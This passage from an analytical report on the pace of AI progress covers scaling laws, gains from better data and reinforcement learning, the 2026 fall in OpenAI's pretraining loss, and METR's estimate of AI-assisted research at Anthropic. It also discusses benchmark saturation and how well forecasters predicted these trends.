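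The same progress is a smaller percentage drop if the loss includes a floor that scaling can't reduce. If a model has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and both double in a year, the training compute quadruples. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, falls by 22%, but the total loss falls by only 6%.

The formula treats the inputs as independent, but they often aren't. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help more at larger scales. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who measured the design only on small runs would credit it with a factor of 1.1 and attribute the remaining factor of 3.6 to compute. The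 total gain is the same either way, but the share attributed to each cause depends on the scale at which the design is measured.

### Better data and better model designs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate progress due to better training recipes from progress due to better text. They trained small models using combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

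The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year. Loss then falls by 10% a year instead of 7% on the first example task, and by 26% instead of 19% on the second.

These figures may not hold for large models. Removing poor text helps a small model a great deal because its capacity is limited. A large model can absorb more text of every kind, so filtering may help it less. Patel and Han also point out that many changes in model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure. Improvements in data could also run out, since developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so far. The experiment did not test whether machine-written text can sustain these improvements.

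### The acceleration since 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024, at least on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and compared how well the curves predicted later results from earlier ones.

Progress sped up on three of the measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Two straight lines fit each of them best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 for its own index, which then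 rose 90% faster, and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon, which then grew 40% faster.

The data do not show whether the pace changed only once or kept increasing, because several curves that keep getting steeper fit the individual measures almost as well as a single change does.

The analysis found no speedup on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models must solve each problem by writing code, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such tight restrictions. But the analysis could have missed a change, because only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models.

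### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the 2024 change. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can do the scoring, as with math problems that have known answers or code that must pass tests, developers can produce as much feedback as their computers allow, without waiting for people to write or judge anything.

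*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's list, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would take about a year and a half to gain 22 points, the difference between the two models.

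OpenAI's published pretraining losses support this over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss, so a forecast based on loss alone misses much of the improvement from that stage.

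It is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning itself, because developers also began letting models use much more compute when answering. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within the same few months.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining sped up later. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models released since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring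 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

If the exponent and the remaining reducible loss stay about the same, the loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows seven times as fast. Effective compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000-fold, a year. It is more plausible that the loss had been falling abnormally slowly before.

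gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to larger training runs at once. If so, much of the 2026 pace is a catch-up that OpenAI cannot repeat. gw doesn't claim to have shown this, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

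Part of the pattern could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's sample of code was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, and the two companies measured loss on different text.

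When loss began to fall faster, capability did not speed up as sharply. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor a similar one from METR changed pace at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. That would explain why capability rose through 2024 and 2025 even though pretraining contributed little.

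### AI doing part of the research

AI can also speed up progress by helping develop the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

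The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
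| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that guess is right, Anthropic without AI's help would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

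Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks were also close to the maximum. METR's figures are for tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to less structured work. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

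The adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning could be a simpler explanation for at least part of the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. OpenAI's speed-up came with large-scale reinforcement learning, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's could be the result of the same change a year later.

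This objection fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, but it is weaker against METR's private evidence, which covered more than benchmark scores. The next year should help separate the two accounts, because a delayed switch to reinforcement learning would raise the speed once and then leave it steady, while AI assistance should keep raising it as the models get better. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

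AI assistance may also speed up some kinds of research more than others. Researchers made many past improvements in training text by trial and error, training models on different text and comparing the results. Patel and Han, citing Ryan Greenblatt, note that AI systems could do this work. For that to work, each trial has to be quick and its result easy to interpret, which is less often true of experiments involving robots or patients.

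### Data from the physical world

A program can check a million answers overnight, but a robot has to carry out each attempt in real time. The hardware also wears out, and someone has to reset the scene. Large collections of robot recordings are therefore expensive. The 270,000 hours that Generalist AI used equal about 135 years of full-time work.

A low exponent delays improvement more when data grow slowly. If a company doubled its demonstrations every year, halving the failure rate in the peg-fitting experiments would take about 17 months with 10 millimetres of clearance and more than five years with 4 millimetres. If its demonstrations grew tenfold every year, it would take about 5 months with 10 millimetres and 19 months with 4 millimetres.

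METR found slower progress in Tesla's self-driving than in intellectual tasks. Slow data collection may also be part of the reason, though Tesla records its customers' driving and so has a great deal of data. Progress may be limited more by how rarely dangerous situations occur than by the number of hours recorded. Simulation can easily produce more of these situations, which helps if what a model learns from them carries over to real roads.

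### The fastest crossings of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

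The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores comes entirely from how the testers connected the model to the environments. Some progress on other agent tests could likewise come from better tools and instructions instead of better models.

Log-odds make it possible to compare this speed with others:

| Tasks | Change | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% to 79% in eight months | About 9 or more |
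| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40% to 94% in about nine months | About 4 |
| METR's software tasks | Doubling time of four months, slope of 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Written work tasks rated by experienced workers | Trend from 2023 to 2025 | 0.41 |

The FrontierMath scores come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and the last row comes from Mertens and colleagues. The rows cover different periods, and part of the contrast comes from how the tests are built. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, a slightly better model can solve most of them at once, whereas scores on a test with a wide range of difficulty rise gradually even when models improve just as fast.

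A domain can also be behind without improving slowly, as METR found for computer use in 2025.

### How much checkable answers explain

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in a November 2026 essay, "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This may mean that some domains improve faster than others mostly because their tasks are easier to verify.

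There is good evidence for part of this. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in mathematics and programming, where scoring is easy. The four speeds in the table also fit this explanation, since the slowest is for work that only people could judge. That comparison is imperfect, because disagreement between human raters can make progress look slower than it is.

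But tasks with checkable answers also improve at very different speeds. Epoch AI collected dated scores on five benchmarks, all of which a program can grade. The table compares the best score among models released by the end of November 2024 with the best by the end of September 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | November 2024 | September 2025 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 2% | 25% | 2.8 |
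| Aider Polyglot | Programming | 52% | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 62% | 87% | 1.4 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from images | 40% | 66% | 1.1 |
| SimpleBench | Common-sense trick questions | 42% | 62% | 0.8 |

Mathematics gained more than three times as much as common sense. The order of the capabilities between them is uncertain. For example, questions in VPCT, the visual physics test, have three possible answers, and correcting for lucky guesses would roughly double its gain. Visual physics therefore did not clearly improve more slowly than programming over these months, even though many earlier models had scored no better than chance on VPCT.

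WeirdML is a stronger counterexample to the idea that checkable answers are enough to speed up progress. A program scores it, and it requires programming, the skill in which models were improving fastest elsewhere, yet progress on it did not speed up.

An alternative explanation is that capabilities improve faster where companies spend more effort. Epoch AI notes that developers have explicitly targeted mathematics and programming. This would explain WeirdML's steady pace, since few customers need a model to work under its conditions of five attempts and no tools. However, effort and checkability are hard to separate, because companies have more reason to invest in domains where training works well. The supply of practice problems also matters. Developers can gather huge numbers of mathematics problems with known answers, but far fewer trick questions like those in SimpleBench.

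The pattern may also come partly from which tests researchers build. Tests with checkable answers are easy to run on every new model, so there are many dated scores for mathematics and few for negotiation or teaching. A lack of measured progress on open-ended work can therefore mean that nobody measured it. Researchers also tend to design new tests that current models fail. Scores on these tests start near zero and rise quickly if the tests are only slightly too hard for current models.

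Tests also stop being informative at different times. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when its leading models had become statistically indistinguishable near the highest observed score. Their index is

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Benchmarks assembled by experts took longer to saturate. Hiding the test questions from the public made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had hidden questions.

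The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To prevent very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The saturation index is then 0.77, which counts as high. With all 500 questions included, it would be 0.003, which counts as very low. Switching to the full number of questions left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, though their ranking hardly changed. The finding that older tests are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

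Akhtar and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests did not clearly saturate sooner than tests with open-ended answers. This is only weak evidence that checkability doesn't matter, because the two groups of tests differed in age and a program can check many open-ended answers, such as code.

Saturation can also hide progress. Once the leading models all score about 95% on a test, further improvement doesn't show in the scores until someone builds a harder one. METR's researchers have met this problem in their own work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

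On this evidence, checkable answers make very fast progress possible but do not guarantee it. Developers also need a reason to work on the task and enough problems to train on. A direct test would be to choose two checkable skills that developers have neglected, give one the training effort that programming receives, and see whether it improves faster than the other.

### How well forecasters foresaw these speeds

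In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
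| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
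| Solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, and most people correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

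Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, which makes gains at low scores look too small. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20% and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

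Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% when more data came in by July 2026. At those rates, an advance that the scenario predicted would take a year would take 16 to 18 months. That error is much smaller than the one in the AI researchers' estimate for the mathematics problem, which was off by about 28 years.

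These results are weaker evidence of individual skill than the number of questions suggests. The forecasts covered the same 18 months, and a single change in trend affected most of the capability measures. Someone who guessed correctly that the faster pace would continue could do well on nearly all of them.
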